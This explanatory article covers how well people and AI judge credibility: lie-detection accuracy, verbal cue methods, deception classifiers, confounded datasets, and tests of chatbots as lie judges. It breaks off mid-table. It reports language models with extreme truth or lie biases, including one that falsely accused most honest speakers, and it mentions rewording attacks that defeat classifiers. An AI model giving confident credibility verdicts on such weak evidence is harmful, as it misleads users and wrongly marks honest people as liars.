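# Can AI judge who is telling the truth? Credibility judgments about witnesses, claimants and speakers

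## What is a credibility judgment, and how well do people make one?

A credibility judgment is an assessment of how far a person, or what the person says, deserves belief. Juries make such judgments about witnesses, immigration officers about asylum applicants, and police about suspects and complainants. Most people make several a day about colleagues and relatives, usually without noticing. AI systems, from chatbots to software that analyses a face or a voice, now make some of these judgments too. How good those systems need to be depends partly on how good people are. Psychologists largely agree that people do only slightly better than chance when they have nothing but the speaker to go on.

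Suppose a shop assistant tells a court about a robbery. She says the man came in at half past eight in a grey jacket, apologised, asked for a carrier bag and emptied the till into it. She answers slowly and looks at her hands. The shop's camera recorded the robbery at ten to nine, and the man's jacket was blue.

Deciding whether to believe her means judging several things. Honesty is whether she believes what she says, and nothing here suggests that she doesn't. Accuracy is whether things happened as she describes them, and on two points they did not. A witness can be honest but wrong, or say something true while trying to lie. Plausibility is how well her story fits what the listener already thinks robbers do. A juror may think she invented a robber who apologises, even though the camera shows him leaving with the carrier bag. Demeanour is how a person speaks and behaves while testifying,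 as distinct from what they say. Her slowness and lowered eyes could come from guilt, but also from fear, tiredness or the effort of speaking a second language.

Only honesty concerns lying, and most of the research deals with the veracity judgment, the narrower verdict on whether a statement is honest or a lie. A perfect lie detector would find the shop assistant honest but would not reveal that the assistant had the time and the jacket wrong. Listeners' own assumptions, including those about accent, affect how they judge plausibility and demeanour. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker is due.

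AI systems judge people's credibility in three ways. The first is an explicit verdict. A user describes a quarrel to a chatbot and asks who is telling the truth, or an investigator runs a statement through a deception classifier, which is software trained on labelled honest and deceptive statements to sort new ones. The chatbot runs on a general-purpose language model that was not trained for lie detection and gives a verdict because a prompt asks for one. The second is an implicit verdict, which occurs often. A model rates the strength of a complaint, or writes in an interview summary that the applicant "claims" one thing and "confirmed" another, and the reader adopts a credibility judgment that nobody requested. Third, some devices assess demeanour from the face or voice and may ignore the words altogether.

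### How researchers score a judge

To measure how accurately a person or machine judges credibility, a researcher needs ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether each statement was honest. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) ranks ground truth as strongest when the researcher can check the statement itself, such as a description of a video the speaker has just watched. It is weaker when researchers tell participants to lie and trust them to comply, and weaker still when they infer the lie from something else, such as a court's decision. In a real trial, nobody has ground truth at the outset.

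In this research, accuracy means the share of a judge's verdicts that are right, not how accurate a witness is. In most experiments half the statements are lies, so guessing scores 50%. Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, which two other measures distinguish. The detection rate is the share of lies that a judge calls lies, and the false accusation rate is the share of honest statements that a judge calls lies. Someone who calls every statement a lie scores 100% on both, but has only 50% accuracy when half the statements are lies.

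Such a person has an extreme lie bias, a tendency to call statements lies whether or not they are. The opposite tendency is truth bias. The usual measure is the share of all statements that a judge calls honest, and anything above 50% counts as truth bias. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) applies this measure to language models. The 50% threshold makes sense only when about half the statements are honest. If nine in ten are honest, a judge who calls nine in ten honest has shown no bias.

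The base rate is the share of lies among the statements being judged. Experimenters usually set it at 50%, and outside experiments it is almost always unknown. The last measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false accusation rate. A verdict of "lie" should multiply the odds that the statement is a lie by this ratio. At a ratio of 1 the verdict carries no information, because the judge accuses honest speakers at the same rate as liars.

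### What people score

The standard figure comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled earlier studies from 206 documents, the oldest from 1941, with 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 people, most often students, watched 16 strangers on video, each speaking for about 52 seconds, and judged each statement true or false. They had no special training or equipment.

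On average the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the honest statements, so their false accusation rate was 39%. They caught 47% of the lies, which is their detection rate. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. They called about 56% of all statements honest, which is a mild truth bias.

The figure is stable. Of 292 groups of judges, the best averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but fewer than one group in seven got above 60%, and Bond and DePaulo attribute the occasional high score to chance in small samples. They also argue that people have some ability. Measured against the spread between judges, the gap between how people rate lies and how they rate truths is larger than most effects that social psychologists study. The ability is consistent, but far too small to show whether a particular speaker is telling the truth.

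Seeing the speaker helps less than most people would expect. People who had only silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for those who had only sound and 54% for those who had both. In experiments that compared the media directly, people did better with a written transcript than with silent video, and there was no significant difference between transcripts and full recordings. Yet Bond and DePaulo point out that American judges instruct jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand".

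Demeanour can also count against the people with most to lose. When speakers had a special motive to be believed, viewers of silent video called 47% of them honest, against 54% of speakers with no such motive. Bond and DePaulo suggest that fear of being disbelieved makes people look the way liars are expected to look, whether or not they are lying. Experiments that varied the motive directly found motivated lies slightly easier to tell from truths, but comparisons across studies found no such advantage. Under either result, an anxious complainant who is telling the truth may still look dishonest.

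Professionals are no better than lay people at judging who is telling the truth. Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which students or other lay people judged the same statements as police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and others whose work exposes them to lies, and the experts had no advantage. Across the whole literature, experts were right 54.5% of the time and everyone else 53.3%, a gap that disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the studies. Experts were also more suspicious, judging 52% of statements honest, compared with 56% for everyone else. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) pooled 108 studies with 16,537 participants and reached the same result for police, detectives, judges and psychologists. Age, education, experience, gender and confidence made no significant difference to accuracy.

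Science News' *Lie defectives* describes later work in which Bond and DePaulo looked at whether a few people are much better than average at telling who is lying. The best individual score was about 75%, no higher than the best score to expect if that many people had all been guessing.

Researchers have tested murderers' lies, lies told during criminal interrogations and lies between long-term acquaintances, and Bond and DePaulo report that scores stay within a few points of 50%. They cite these results in reply to the common complaint that laboratory lies are trivial and real ones would show. They also raise a reservation that seems more important, which is that the experiments make people decide on the spot from the statement alone. When other researchers asked people how they had uncovered a lie in real life, few mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. Most had learned of it days or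 months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. So the 54% applies to judgments of a brief statement, and a court with phone records and cross-examination has much more to work with. A chatbot given one side of a quarrel is closer to the laboratory judge, and it usually lacks even the other person's own words.

### Why the signs of lying are so weak

*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) explains these scores by suggesting that either people look for the wrong signs or the right signs are too faint to be much use. People around the world do wrongly expect liars to avoid eye contact and act nervous. But correcting these beliefs would help only if better signs existed, and the evidence for that is discouraging.

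DePaulo and colleagues (2003), in *Cues to deception*, combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues, meaning behaviours that might differ between liars and truth-tellers. They found that liars were less forthcoming and more tense, told less compelling stories, and included fewer of the small imperfections of ordinary speech. Many behaviours had little or no visible link to lying. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, lists the cues in that meta-analysis with at least ten studies behind them, and a selection follows. The effect size is the gap between the average lie and the average truth, in units of the ordinary spread between statements. A plus sign means that liars show more of the behaviour.

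| Cue | Studies | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Number of details | 24 | −0.30 |
| Vocal pitch | 21 | +0.21 |
| Fidgeting | 14 | +0.16 |
| Foot and leg movements | 28 | −0.09 |
| Blinking | 17 | +0.07 |
| Eye contact | 32 | +0.01 |
| Smiling | 27 | 0.00 |

Even the strongest of these cues is weak. By the conversion formula that Loconte and colleagues use, a cue with an effect size of 0.30 would on its own sort about 56% of a balanced set of statements correctly. Many of the cue studies measure the behaviour itself, not an observer's impression of it, so a machine that reads faces more precisely doesn't help where the behaviour hardly differs between liars and truth-tellers.

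The effects have also shrunk as research went on. A 1981 meta-analysis found a very large effect for vocal pitch, 2.26, but by 2003 the estimate had fallen to 0.21. Levine finds the same pattern across cues, which look weaker the more often researchers have studied them. Simulations in Luke's *Lessons From Pinocchio* suggest that even the published effects may be greatly inflated, because small studies tend to be published only when their results are striking.

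Within a single experiment, cues often work fairly well. Levine cites a later meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond in which combining all the cues in a study separated lies from truths with an average accuracy of 68%. But a cue that works in one study fails in the next or indicates the opposite. Levine attributes this to overfitting, in which researchers choose the cue weights that best fit their own small set of statements, then report how well those weights fit the same set. Software that learns from labelled statements can overfit in the same way.

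In a 2005 experiment, Levine and colleagues trained one group to look for four cues that earlier research had linked to lying, and another group to look for four cues that it had not. The group with the supposedly valid cues did worse than both the other group and people with no training. When the researchers coded the recordings, they found that three of those four cues were linked to telling the truth rather than lying in these statements. The two speakers also differed from each other far more (effect sizes of up to 2.72) than lies differed from truths (0.35 at most), so anyone who judges by demeanour is mostly picking up differences between speakers.

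Training generally raises accuracy by four or five percentage points, according to Levine's summary of three meta-analyses. In one of them, trained judges caught 55% of lies, compared with 49% for untrained judges, but recognised 56% of truths, compared with 58%. Much of the gain therefore comes from judges becoming more suspicious. In a 2005 experiment, valid training raised accuracy from 50% to 58%, and bogus training raised it to 56%.

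### Truth-default theory

*Truth Default Theory* sums up Levine's explanation of the human record, which is that people assume by default that what they hear is honest. The possibility of a lie doesn't occur to them unless something triggers it, such as an obvious motive, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, or a warning from a third party. Levine first took this for lazy thinking but later came to see it as useful, because conversation could hardly work without it and the default is usually right, since most people are honest most of the time. It does let the occasional liar go undetected. Accuracy therefore depends on the base rate, the share of statements that are true. People who recognise 61% of truths and 47% of lies will be right more often when most statements are true than when most are lies, without any change in skill. Laboratory studies probably understate the default,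 because they tell people to consider whether each statement is a lie, which people seldom do unprompted.

Levine and Street's *Lie–truth judgments* compares truth-default theory with the adaptive lie detector account, which denies that there is a default. On the adaptive account, people weigh whatever information they have, roughly as a statistician would. Good evidence about the particular statement decides the judgment. Without it, people rely on what they expect in that setting, and since they mostly expect honesty, they lean towards belief. The two accounts make many of the same predictions, but they differ where people expect lies, because the adaptive account predicts a lie bias there. Levine reports that he has never seen a lie bias in his own data, but in at least one group result, from Bond and DePaulo, fewer than half the viewers believed motivated speakers on silent video. The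 dispute matters for any official who has come to think that most applicants lie.

Under all the theories, demeanour is a poor guide, and Levine recommends attending to content and context instead. He describes a 2014 field experiment by Ormerod and Dando that tested this at international airports. Security agents received two weeks' training, either in spotting suspicious behaviour or in actively questioning passengers about what they said. The agents who watched for suspicious signs caught 3% of the mock passengers the researchers sent through, while those who asked questions caught about two-thirds.

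### Methods that code the words

Psychologists have built several methods on that idea. Intuition takes in a speaker whole and delivers an impression. A structured method fixes in advance which features of the words matter, and a trained coder then goes through the transcript and scores them, ideally without knowing anything about the speaker. Take this invented statement from a man accounting for his evening:

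"I got to the station about ten past six, no, later, because the kiosk had shut. It smelled of wet coats. I rang my sister from the platform, and then the guard said, 'That one's not coming, love.'"

Criteria-Based Content Analysis began in Germany as a way to assess children's testimony in sexual abuse cases. Its premise is that accounts of real experience contain things that someone making up a story would not think of or would not dare to include. The coder looks for a coherent but loosely ordered story, plenty of detail, a setting in time and place, reported speech, unusual details, unprompted corrections and admitted gaps in memory. The man's "no, later" and the guard's odd remark both count in his favour, though an untrained listener might well hold them against him.

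Reality Monitoring comes from research on how people tell their memories of real events from things they only imagined. Real memories should contain more detail about the senses, place, time and feelings, while imagined ones should contain more reasoning. The smell of wet coats, the platform and the time suggest a real memory. But "because the kiosk had shut" is an inference, so a Reality Monitoring coder may count it as a sign of imagination. The same sentence can therefore raise a man's score under the first method and lower it under the second. Loconte and colleagues, drawing on earlier meta-analyses, put the accuracy of both methods at about 70%.

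A third approach counts only details that somebody could check. Liars want to sound detailed but fear being caught, so they should prefer details that nobody can check. Here the call to the sister counts because it left a record, and the guard counts as a possible witness, but the wet coats don't count. This approach does noticeably worse, with a pooled accuracy of just under 60%, perhaps because it relies on a single cue. In practice, it may be more useful for identifying details that someone can then go and check.

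The last method changes the interview instead of the coding. Lying is supposed to take more mental effort than telling the truth, so the interviewer makes the task harder, for instance by asking the man to recount his evening backwards, starting with the guard. A liar, with less capacity to spare, should then give a less detailed or more muddled account. Pooled accuracy is 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews.

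These methods raise accuracy substantially, from 54% to about 70%, but still get about three verdicts in ten wrong. Loconte and colleagues note that software for the task has similar accuracy. The comparison with intuition is not quite even, because some of these methods use trained coders or interviews designed to draw out a long account, while the judges in Bond and DePaulo's pool saw a stranger on video for under a minute. Levine's objection about overfitting also applies wherever researchers tested a cut-off score on the same statements they had used to choose it.

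The methods also need a detailed account in the speaker's own words. A bare denial ("I wasn't there") gives a coder nothing to count, even if it is honest. A truthful speaker who has a poor memory or is using a second language may supply few of the details that earn a good score. Someone else's paraphrase loses most of those details. If the man's sister types into a chatbot that "he says he was stuck at the station", she leaves out the correction, the coats and the guard.

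## How accurately does software trained on true and false statements detect lies?

Trained software classifies about three in four statements correctly when half of them are lies. That is well above the 54% that people score by intuition, and about the same as methods in which a trained person codes a transcript by hand. But results vary widely around that average. Most researchers tested their software on statements collected in the same way as its training data, and some of the highest scores come from datasets in which a program can separate true statements from false ones without detecting lies.

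### From a statement to a verdict

Building a deception classifier starts with a collection of statements, usually a few hundred or a few thousand, typed or transcribed. Researchers label each one honest or a lie, turn the text into numbers, train a model to connect the numbers with the labels, and test it on other statements. The invented statement from the man accounting for his evening can go through the same steps:

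"I got to the station about ten past six, no, later, because the kiosk had shut. It smelled of wet coats. I rang my sister from the platform, and then the guard said, 'That one's not coming, love.'"

The oldest way to turn this into numbers is to count categories of words. A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count looks up each word in a dictionary and reports how much of the text falls into categories such as negation, self-reference, emotion and the senses. Psychological theories predict whether lying should raise or lower many of these counts. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) lists the usual predictions, including that liars use more negations and fewer first-person and sensory words. The man's 38 words include two negations ("no" and "not"), three first-person words ("I" twice, and "my") and one sensory word ("smelled").

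Counting words doesn't capture how they are used. His "no" corrects a time, which a human coder would probably count in his favor. The "not" and "love" are the guard's words. A dictionary may well count "love" as positive emotion, although the guard is only using it to address a stranger on a platform.

A second way is to count how often each word occurs. Every word in the training statements gets its own column, and the man's statement scores 4 for "the", 2 for "I" and 1 for "kiosk". Researchers often give less weight to words that appear in nearly every statement. This method ignores word order, and it also ignores "kiosk" if no training statement contained that word.

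Embeddings are a newer method. A language model converts the whole statement into a list of hundreds of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A story about a missed bus would get a list similar to this one's. Nobody can say what any single number in the list stands for, which makes the verdict harder to explain to a court.

Training then finds the weights that best separate the labelled lies from the labelled truths. In logistic regression, one of the simplest models, the software multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to a starting value. It then uses the formula 1/(1 + e^−z) to convert the total, z, into a probability that the statement is a lie. The calculation below for the man's statement uses invented weights that follow the expectations above.

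| Item | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | +0.3 |
| Negations | 2 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| First-person words | 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Sensory words | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total (z) | | | +0.2 |

A total of 0.2 gives a 55% probability of a lie, so with the cut-off at 50% the verdict is "lie". His correction of the time added 0.3 to the total, and without it the verdict would have been "truth". Real classifiers do the same kind of arithmetic with dozens or thousands of such numbers, and usually use the share of words in each category instead of the raw count.

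More elaborate models replace the weighted sum with a neural network. The most successful of these have been transformers such as BERT, a fairly small language model trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Researchers fine-tune BERT, or train it further, on the labelled statements and don't have to choose features themselves. Users can also ask a general-purpose language model for a verdict without fine-tuning it.

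The last step is to test the software. In cross-validation, researchers split their dataset into, for example, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until they have tested on each part once. In a hold-out test, they set one part aside for testing from the start. In both methods, the test statements come from the same collection as the training statements, so the writers had the same task and instructions. A harder test uses a separately collected dataset.

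### What the models scored

The largest survey of this work is a meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues, which covers 25 years, 289 reports and 6,136 models (trained classifiers, each with its own score). Many reports gave no accuracy figure or left out details of the method, so the pooled estimate uses 3,653 models from 161 reports, tested on 97 datasets. Pooled accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) for datasets with equal numbers of lies and truths. The main literature search took place in March 2025, and a smaller one in January 2026 added the rest of 2025, so the survey doesn't include classifiers built on language models released during 2026.

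The survey also compared methods, adjusting each comparison for the other choices that researchers had made.

| Choice | Compared with | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned transformers | Simple statistical models | +3.5 |
| Large language models, mostly prompted | Simple statistical models | −1.2 |
| Embeddings | Word categories and similar counts | +1.5 |
| Word frequencies | Word categories and similar counts | +3.1 |
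| Testing on a different dataset | Cross-validation | −4.7 |

These gains are small given how far language technology has come since 2000. Counting individual words did slightly better than embeddings. Fine-tuned transformers helped most, but they almost always work from embeddings, so the data can't separate the two effects. The result for large language models comes from 511 models but only 12 reports, so it depends heavily on how a few teams wrote their prompts. It does agree with a small comparison by Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis in the magazine *ERCIM News*. They gave 150 English and Spanish texts to a fine-tuned BERT and two early chatbots, including ChatGPT 3.5, and BERT usually did better.

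When a verdict could harm someone, Loconte and colleagues would choose a simple model over an opaque one that is only a point or two more accurate, because a person can check how the simple model reached its verdict. They still regard software as the best method available, because it matches hand coding and can handle far more statements.

The 74.4% figure summarizes many studies and is a poor guide to the accuracy of any one program. About 99.6% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Estimated accuracy is 62% for experiments done in person (interval 45% to 76%) and about 80% for experiments done online. Loconte and colleagues suggest that online studies do better because they supply more training data, with about 1,000 statements in the typical online experiment and 277 in the typical in-person study. That may be right, but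 a police interview is much more like the in-person experiments.

Accuracy can also mislead when a dataset has unequal numbers of lies and truths. If nine statements in ten belong to one class, a program that always picks that class is right 90% of the time without analyzing the statements. The average model in the survey would score 83.6% on such a dataset, which is worse than that program.

Researchers tested only 24% of the 6,136 models on a separately collected dataset. But they scored just 29 on the same statements used to train them, a practice that inflates accuracy and was common in earlier research on hand coding.

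### Who decided which statements were lies?

A classifier can only reproduce the distinction in its training labels. Of the 289 reports, 36 (12.46%) used statements that the researchers could check in full, such as accounts of a mock crime. In another 110, researchers told people to lie or be honest and trusted them to comply. People often comply only in part. They slip false details into honest accounts, and many build their lies from things that really happened to them on another occasion.

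In 75 reports the researchers inferred the labels, for example from court decisions or raters' opinions. Raters' opinions are especially problematic because people recognise lies only slightly better than chance, and software trained on those opinions will at best imitate the raters. The remaining reports mixed several kinds of label or didn't explain where the labels came from.

Accuracy was 5.7 points higher for statements with unchecked labels than for those with fully checked labels, and 5.2 points lower for those with labels inferred from sources such as court decisions. For the weakest labels, such as raters' impressions, the statistical model estimates accuracy at 12.8%, far worse than guessing. Loconte and colleagues advise caution with that number because nearly all of those labels came from one type of online data, and the analysis couldn't separate the effect of the labels from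 that of the data type. Such a strange estimate is also a reason to be careful with the other adjusted figures.

The most reused datasets in the field consist of honest and fake hotel reviews, and 74 of the 289 reports relied on them. The honest reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, wrote the fake ones. The two sets therefore differ in who wrote them, where, and why, as well as in honesty. A classifier that separates them may be detecting lies or may be detecting those other differences.

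Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022) tested how much this matters in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, using a dataset in which they could vary one difference at a time. They recruited 1,169 people through the survey site Prolific. Phone owners wrote either an honest review of a phone they had used or one that said the opposite of what they thought. Others reviewed phones of brands they had never owned. The researchers then added Amazon reviews from verified buyers, matched as far as possible by phone and star rating, and trained the same type of classifier on different pairings of these groups of reviews.

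| Differences between the honest and fake reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60–70% |
| Honesty, and whether the writer owned the phone | 66–74% |
| Honesty, and the website | 84–87% |
| All three | 88% |

When the reviews differed only in honesty, the classifier was right about 60% of the time for positive reviews and 70% for negative ones. Accuracy rose to around 85% when the fake reviews came from Prolific and the honest ones from Amazon. Given only presumably honest reviews, the classifier could tell which site they came from almost as accurately as it had separated Prolific fakes from honest Amazon reviews. Prolific writers used more commas and wrote "smartphone" more often.

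Some of the Amazon reviews may have been fake, since sellers have found ways round the verified-purchase label. Even so, a score in the high eighties on reviews from two websites is very weak evidence that a program can detect lying.

**Trial recordings.** The second most reused dataset looks much closer to real use. *Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2015) introduced this set of 121 video clips of witnesses and defendants in public court trials. According to *Can lies be faked?* (2022), it was then the only public video dataset of high-stakes lies, and 24 of the reports in the meta-analysis used its transcripts. The labels are based on the evidence and the verdict.

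Suppose a jury convicts an honest defendant because she seems evasive. Her denial could then enter the dataset as a lie, and a classifier that also treated her manner as a sign of lying would be scored as correct. Even a correct verdict establishes only whether the defendant committed the crime, and a guilty defendant may say a dozen true things in a clip labeled "lie".

Researchers have reported accuracy as high as 99% on these clips. Mambreyan and Punskaya, in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, trained a program to guess the speaker's sex from the video, then called every woman a liar and every man honest. *Can lies be faked?* lists a score of 64.6% for this approach. The program used no information about honesty, so it could beat chance only because women appear more often among the clips labelled as lies. Any classifier trained on these videos can exploit that imbalance, and one that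 did would misjudge honest women more often than honest men in a real courtroom.

Better labels of which statements are true are possible for serious crimes, but they are rare. *The language of high stakes truths and lies* examined statements from 52 interrogations of people who had committed sexually motivated homicides, using physical evidence to establish which statements were true. The true statements contained more words about movement and space than the false ones. There was no significant difference in sensory, emotional or reasoning words, although the theory of Reality Monitoring predicts one.

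### People and software on the same transcripts

Comparing a pooled score for software with one for people is risky because the software and the people judged different statements. *Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues* (Loconte, Battaglini and colleagues, 2025) tested both on the same 62 transcripts of videotaped interviews, which included questions the speakers had not expected. The speaker was honest in 32 of the transcripts and lying in 30.

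Lay judges were right 54.7% of the time, almost exactly the usual figure. Expert judges trained in Reality Monitoring reached 59.4%. A classifier that used features from Reality Monitoring and from research on the mental effort of lying reached 69.4%, and one that used features extracted automatically from the text reached 77.3%. Both classifiers did significantly better than the human judges. A classifier limited to the Reality Monitoring criteria did not, so software had no clear advantage over the experts when it used the same method.

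This is good evidence that software can judge whether a transcript is truthful more accurately than an unaided reader can. The exact figures are less certain because there were only 62 transcripts. A score of 77.3% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, and the better of the two successful classifiers got about five more transcripts right than the other. The experiment also doesn't show how well either would do on interviews about another subject.

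### Lies inside true stories

Nearly all this research gives each statement a single label, true or false. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *Examining embedded lies through computational text analysis*, object that real statements often mix truth and deception, and they treat honesty as a matter of degree. An embedded lie is a lie within an otherwise true account. Of the 289 reports in the meta-analysis, five focused on embedded lies, while 184 dealt with complete fabrication.

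This matters for insurance claims. Someone who really had an operation might exaggerate the side effects to get more compensation, but describe the real ward, drip and delayed appointment from memory. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2026) selected 406 statements about events such as surgery and car accidents, half of them containing embedded lies, for a later experiment on how people use a classifier's advice.

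A man might describe his time at a station truthfully, including the wet coats, the guard's remark and the call to his sister, but lie about the one detail that matters by saying he was there an hour earlier than he was. His account would pass most tests of whether it comes from experience, because it does. Somebody with his sister's phone record could quickly catch the lie, but a classifier working from his words would have very little evidence of it.

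### New subjects, languages and cultures

Software scores 4.7 points lower on average when it is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, but some individual results are much worse. Loconte and colleagues cite work in which software trained on false opinions fell to chance when it had to detect false statements about people's plans. The average drop is probably smaller because a "different dataset" can be another set of reviews on a similar subject. Few researchers studied this until recently, and Velutharambath and Klinger (2023) noted in *UNIDECOR* that most earlier studies had modelled deception in a single domain.

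Velutharambath and colleagues are the most sceptical. They suspected that classifiers succeed by relying on quirks in how researchers collect data, so they designed a task in which lying meant arguing against one's own belief, even if the claim being argued for was true. In the main version, people chose the statement they believed most strongly from a list of ten, such as a claim about whether camels store fat or water in their humps. They explained why they believed it, then wrote one persuasive argument for it and one for the opposite. To raise the stakes, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and warned that the texts would appear in a public forum.

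None of the usual verbal cues had a statistically significant link with deception in three collections, two in German and one in English, with 2,803 texts in all. Trained classifiers, including fine-tuned BERT models, performed close to chance or below it when tested on new topics. The same kinds of classifier scored between 0.7 and 0.8, on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5, on an existing dataset of true and false opinions about issues such as abortion and euthanasia.

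Some cues were also linked to honesty in some of the older datasets and to lying in others. Theory associates a varied vocabulary with honesty, but in most of these datasets it was linked to lying. Writing that scored as more "authentic" was linked to honesty when people gave opinions, but to lying when they described their plans for the week.

The experiment's results may not apply to witnesses, because someone arguing that camels store water in their humps is neither remembering an event nor inventing one. The writers also had little to lose. The experiment still casts doubt on the idea that intending to deceive reliably changes a person's wording. In accounts of events, classifiers may still detect that invented events tend to be described in less detail, but much of that difference disappears when a lie is embedded in a mostly true account.

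The cues also vary with language and culture. In research that Velutharambath and colleagues review, liars from individualistic cultures used "I" less than honest speakers did, while liars from more collectivist cultures used it more. A classifier trained on the first group would apply that cue backwards to the second. Loconte and colleagues report that some cues work across subjects within a language but not across languages. About 82% of the reports in their survey used only English datasets.

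The extra effort of speaking a second language leads honest people to give simpler and less detailed accounts. According to many theories, liars also talk this way. Software trained on native speakers could therefore falsely accuse non-native speakers at a higher rate, even if its overall accuracy looked respectable.

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues found that deliberately rewording a statement can defeat a classifier (*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, 2026).

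### Is there a ceiling at 75%?

Loconte and colleagues take their 74.4% accuracy as a sign of a ceiling between 70% and 75%. Their main argument is that unrelated methods (hand coding, interviews that make lying harder, and combinations of all the cues in a study) all reach between 68% and 71%. This similarity may mean that the statements don't contain enough information for any method to do better, which would also explain why newer ways of representing text have added so little.

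But an average is weak evidence of a ceiling. Many models scored above 74.4%, and an earlier review, *Deception detection with machine learning* (Constancio, Tsunoda and colleagues, 2023), found reported performance ranging from 51% to 100%, with 19 studies above 90%. High scores on the hotel reviews and the trial clips can reasonably be discounted, but nobody has shown that every other high score can be discounted for the same reasons.

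The agreement between methods in the low seventies may also be partly luck, because both figures are probably too high, for different reasons. The figures for hand coding come largely from small samples and are prone to overfitting. The figure for software comes from a literature in which four in ten reports concern fake reviews. Cleaner comparisons tend to give lower figures, with 60% to 70% for Soldner and colleagues' phone owners and an uncertain 62% for experiments done in person.

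Future systems could exceed this ceiling. Loconte and colleagues limit their claim to what current research conventions can achieve, and they propose fine-tuning a single model on a large shared collection of statements in many languages. A more capable model might well find patterns that BERT missed, but it couldn't recover information that the words don't carry. If someone tells a true story and changes only the time by an hour, the wording may contain no sign of the lie. Until a system does better on verified statements from a setting it wasn't trained on, 60% to 70% accuracy seems a safer expectation than 75% for a verdict based on words alone.

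## What happens when a general-purpose language model is asked who is lying?

In most experiments, general-purpose language models are about as bad as people at telling lies from honest statements, and sometimes worse. The exceptions, with scores between 70% and 80%, come from hotel reviews and trial clips, where a program can score well without detecting lies. Models also tend to have much stronger biases than people. A model may call nearly every statement honest in one experiment and most speakers liars in another, and a small change to the prompt can reverse the bias. Nearly all the evidence concerns models that developers have since replaced.

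### The first chatbots called almost everything honest

In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgments of honesty from people and three early chatbots: GPT-3.5, Google's Bard, and ChatSonic, which ran on GPT-4. The statements included hotel reviews and lies that people had told about their personal lives and relationships. People were right 50% to 53% of the time and called 59% to 64% of the statements honest. The chatbots called 67% to 99% honest, depending on the prompt.

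*Reasoning Isn’t Enough* gives the chatbots' results for each prompt.

| What the prompt said about lying | Statements called honest | Detection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whether the writer was lying or truthful | 99% | 1% | 51% |
| Warned that the text might be deceptive | 97% | 5% | 53% |
| Stated that half the texts were deceptive | 67% | 45% | 61% |

With the first prompt, the chatbots missed 99% of the lies. When the prompt told them that half the texts were lies, they caught almost half of the lies, and their accuracy rose by ten points. So they could partly distinguish lies from truths, but they almost never answered "lie" without strong encouragement. Such a prompt is little help outside an experiment, because nobody knows what share of witnesses or colleagues are lying.

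Markowitz and Hancock also found that GPT-4 did not raise the possibility of deception unless the prompt asked about it. So if someone asks a model like this to summarise an interview, the summary will probably present the speaker's account as fact, which is an implicit verdict that the account is true.

### A later model called most suspects liars

David Markowitz then worked with Timothy Levine, who developed truth-default theory. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies with gemini-1.5-flash, a small, fast Google model. The model received audiovisual or audio-only recordings of people and had to judge whether each person was lying and give a reason. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an account from Michigan State University, puts the number of AI judges at more than 19,000, but these were all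 the same model, often with different assigned personas.

In some of the recordings, an interrogator asked people whether they had cheated. The model called more than three-quarters of these people liars. In one study it recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the honest denials, so it falsely accused about 80% of the honest speakers. It was therefore only about 1.07 times as likely to call a liar a liar as to call an honest speaker one (the likelihood ratio), and its verdict of "liar" gave almost no information about who was lying. With equal numbers of lies and truths, its overall accuracy would be about 53%, which is close to the usual human score, but the model accused most speakers, whereas people lean mildly towards belief.

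The model did worse on longer interviews, which averaged a little over two minutes. Its accuracy on them was 42.7%, which is below chance (Cohen, *Can AI detect when a person is lying*). When the researchers made lies as rare as they expect them to be in real life, accuracy fell to 15.9%, probably because the model kept classifying people as liars when most were now honest. People score over 70% on these interviews, so the recordings must contain useful information that the model failed to use, and faint signs of lying can't fully explain its low score.

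The model's best result, 57.7%, came from statements about how people felt about their friends. It classified 71.7% of these speakers as honest, a strong truth bias, although it had shown a strong lie bias in another setting.

### Trial clips, staged lies and reviews

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on three datasets. The first was the 121 trial clips whose labels depend on court outcomes. The second was 320 videos in which people described someone they liked or disliked, truthfully or falsely as the researchers instructed. The third was the 1,600 real and fake hotel reviews.

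The table compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with RoBERTa, a much smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on each dataset. GPT-4o was not fine-tuned, but its prompt included up to ten labelled examples. The last column gives results for two models that were given the video but no transcript or examples.

| Material | GPT-4o, from text | Fine-tuned RoBERTa, from text | Video models, without words |
|---|---|---|---|
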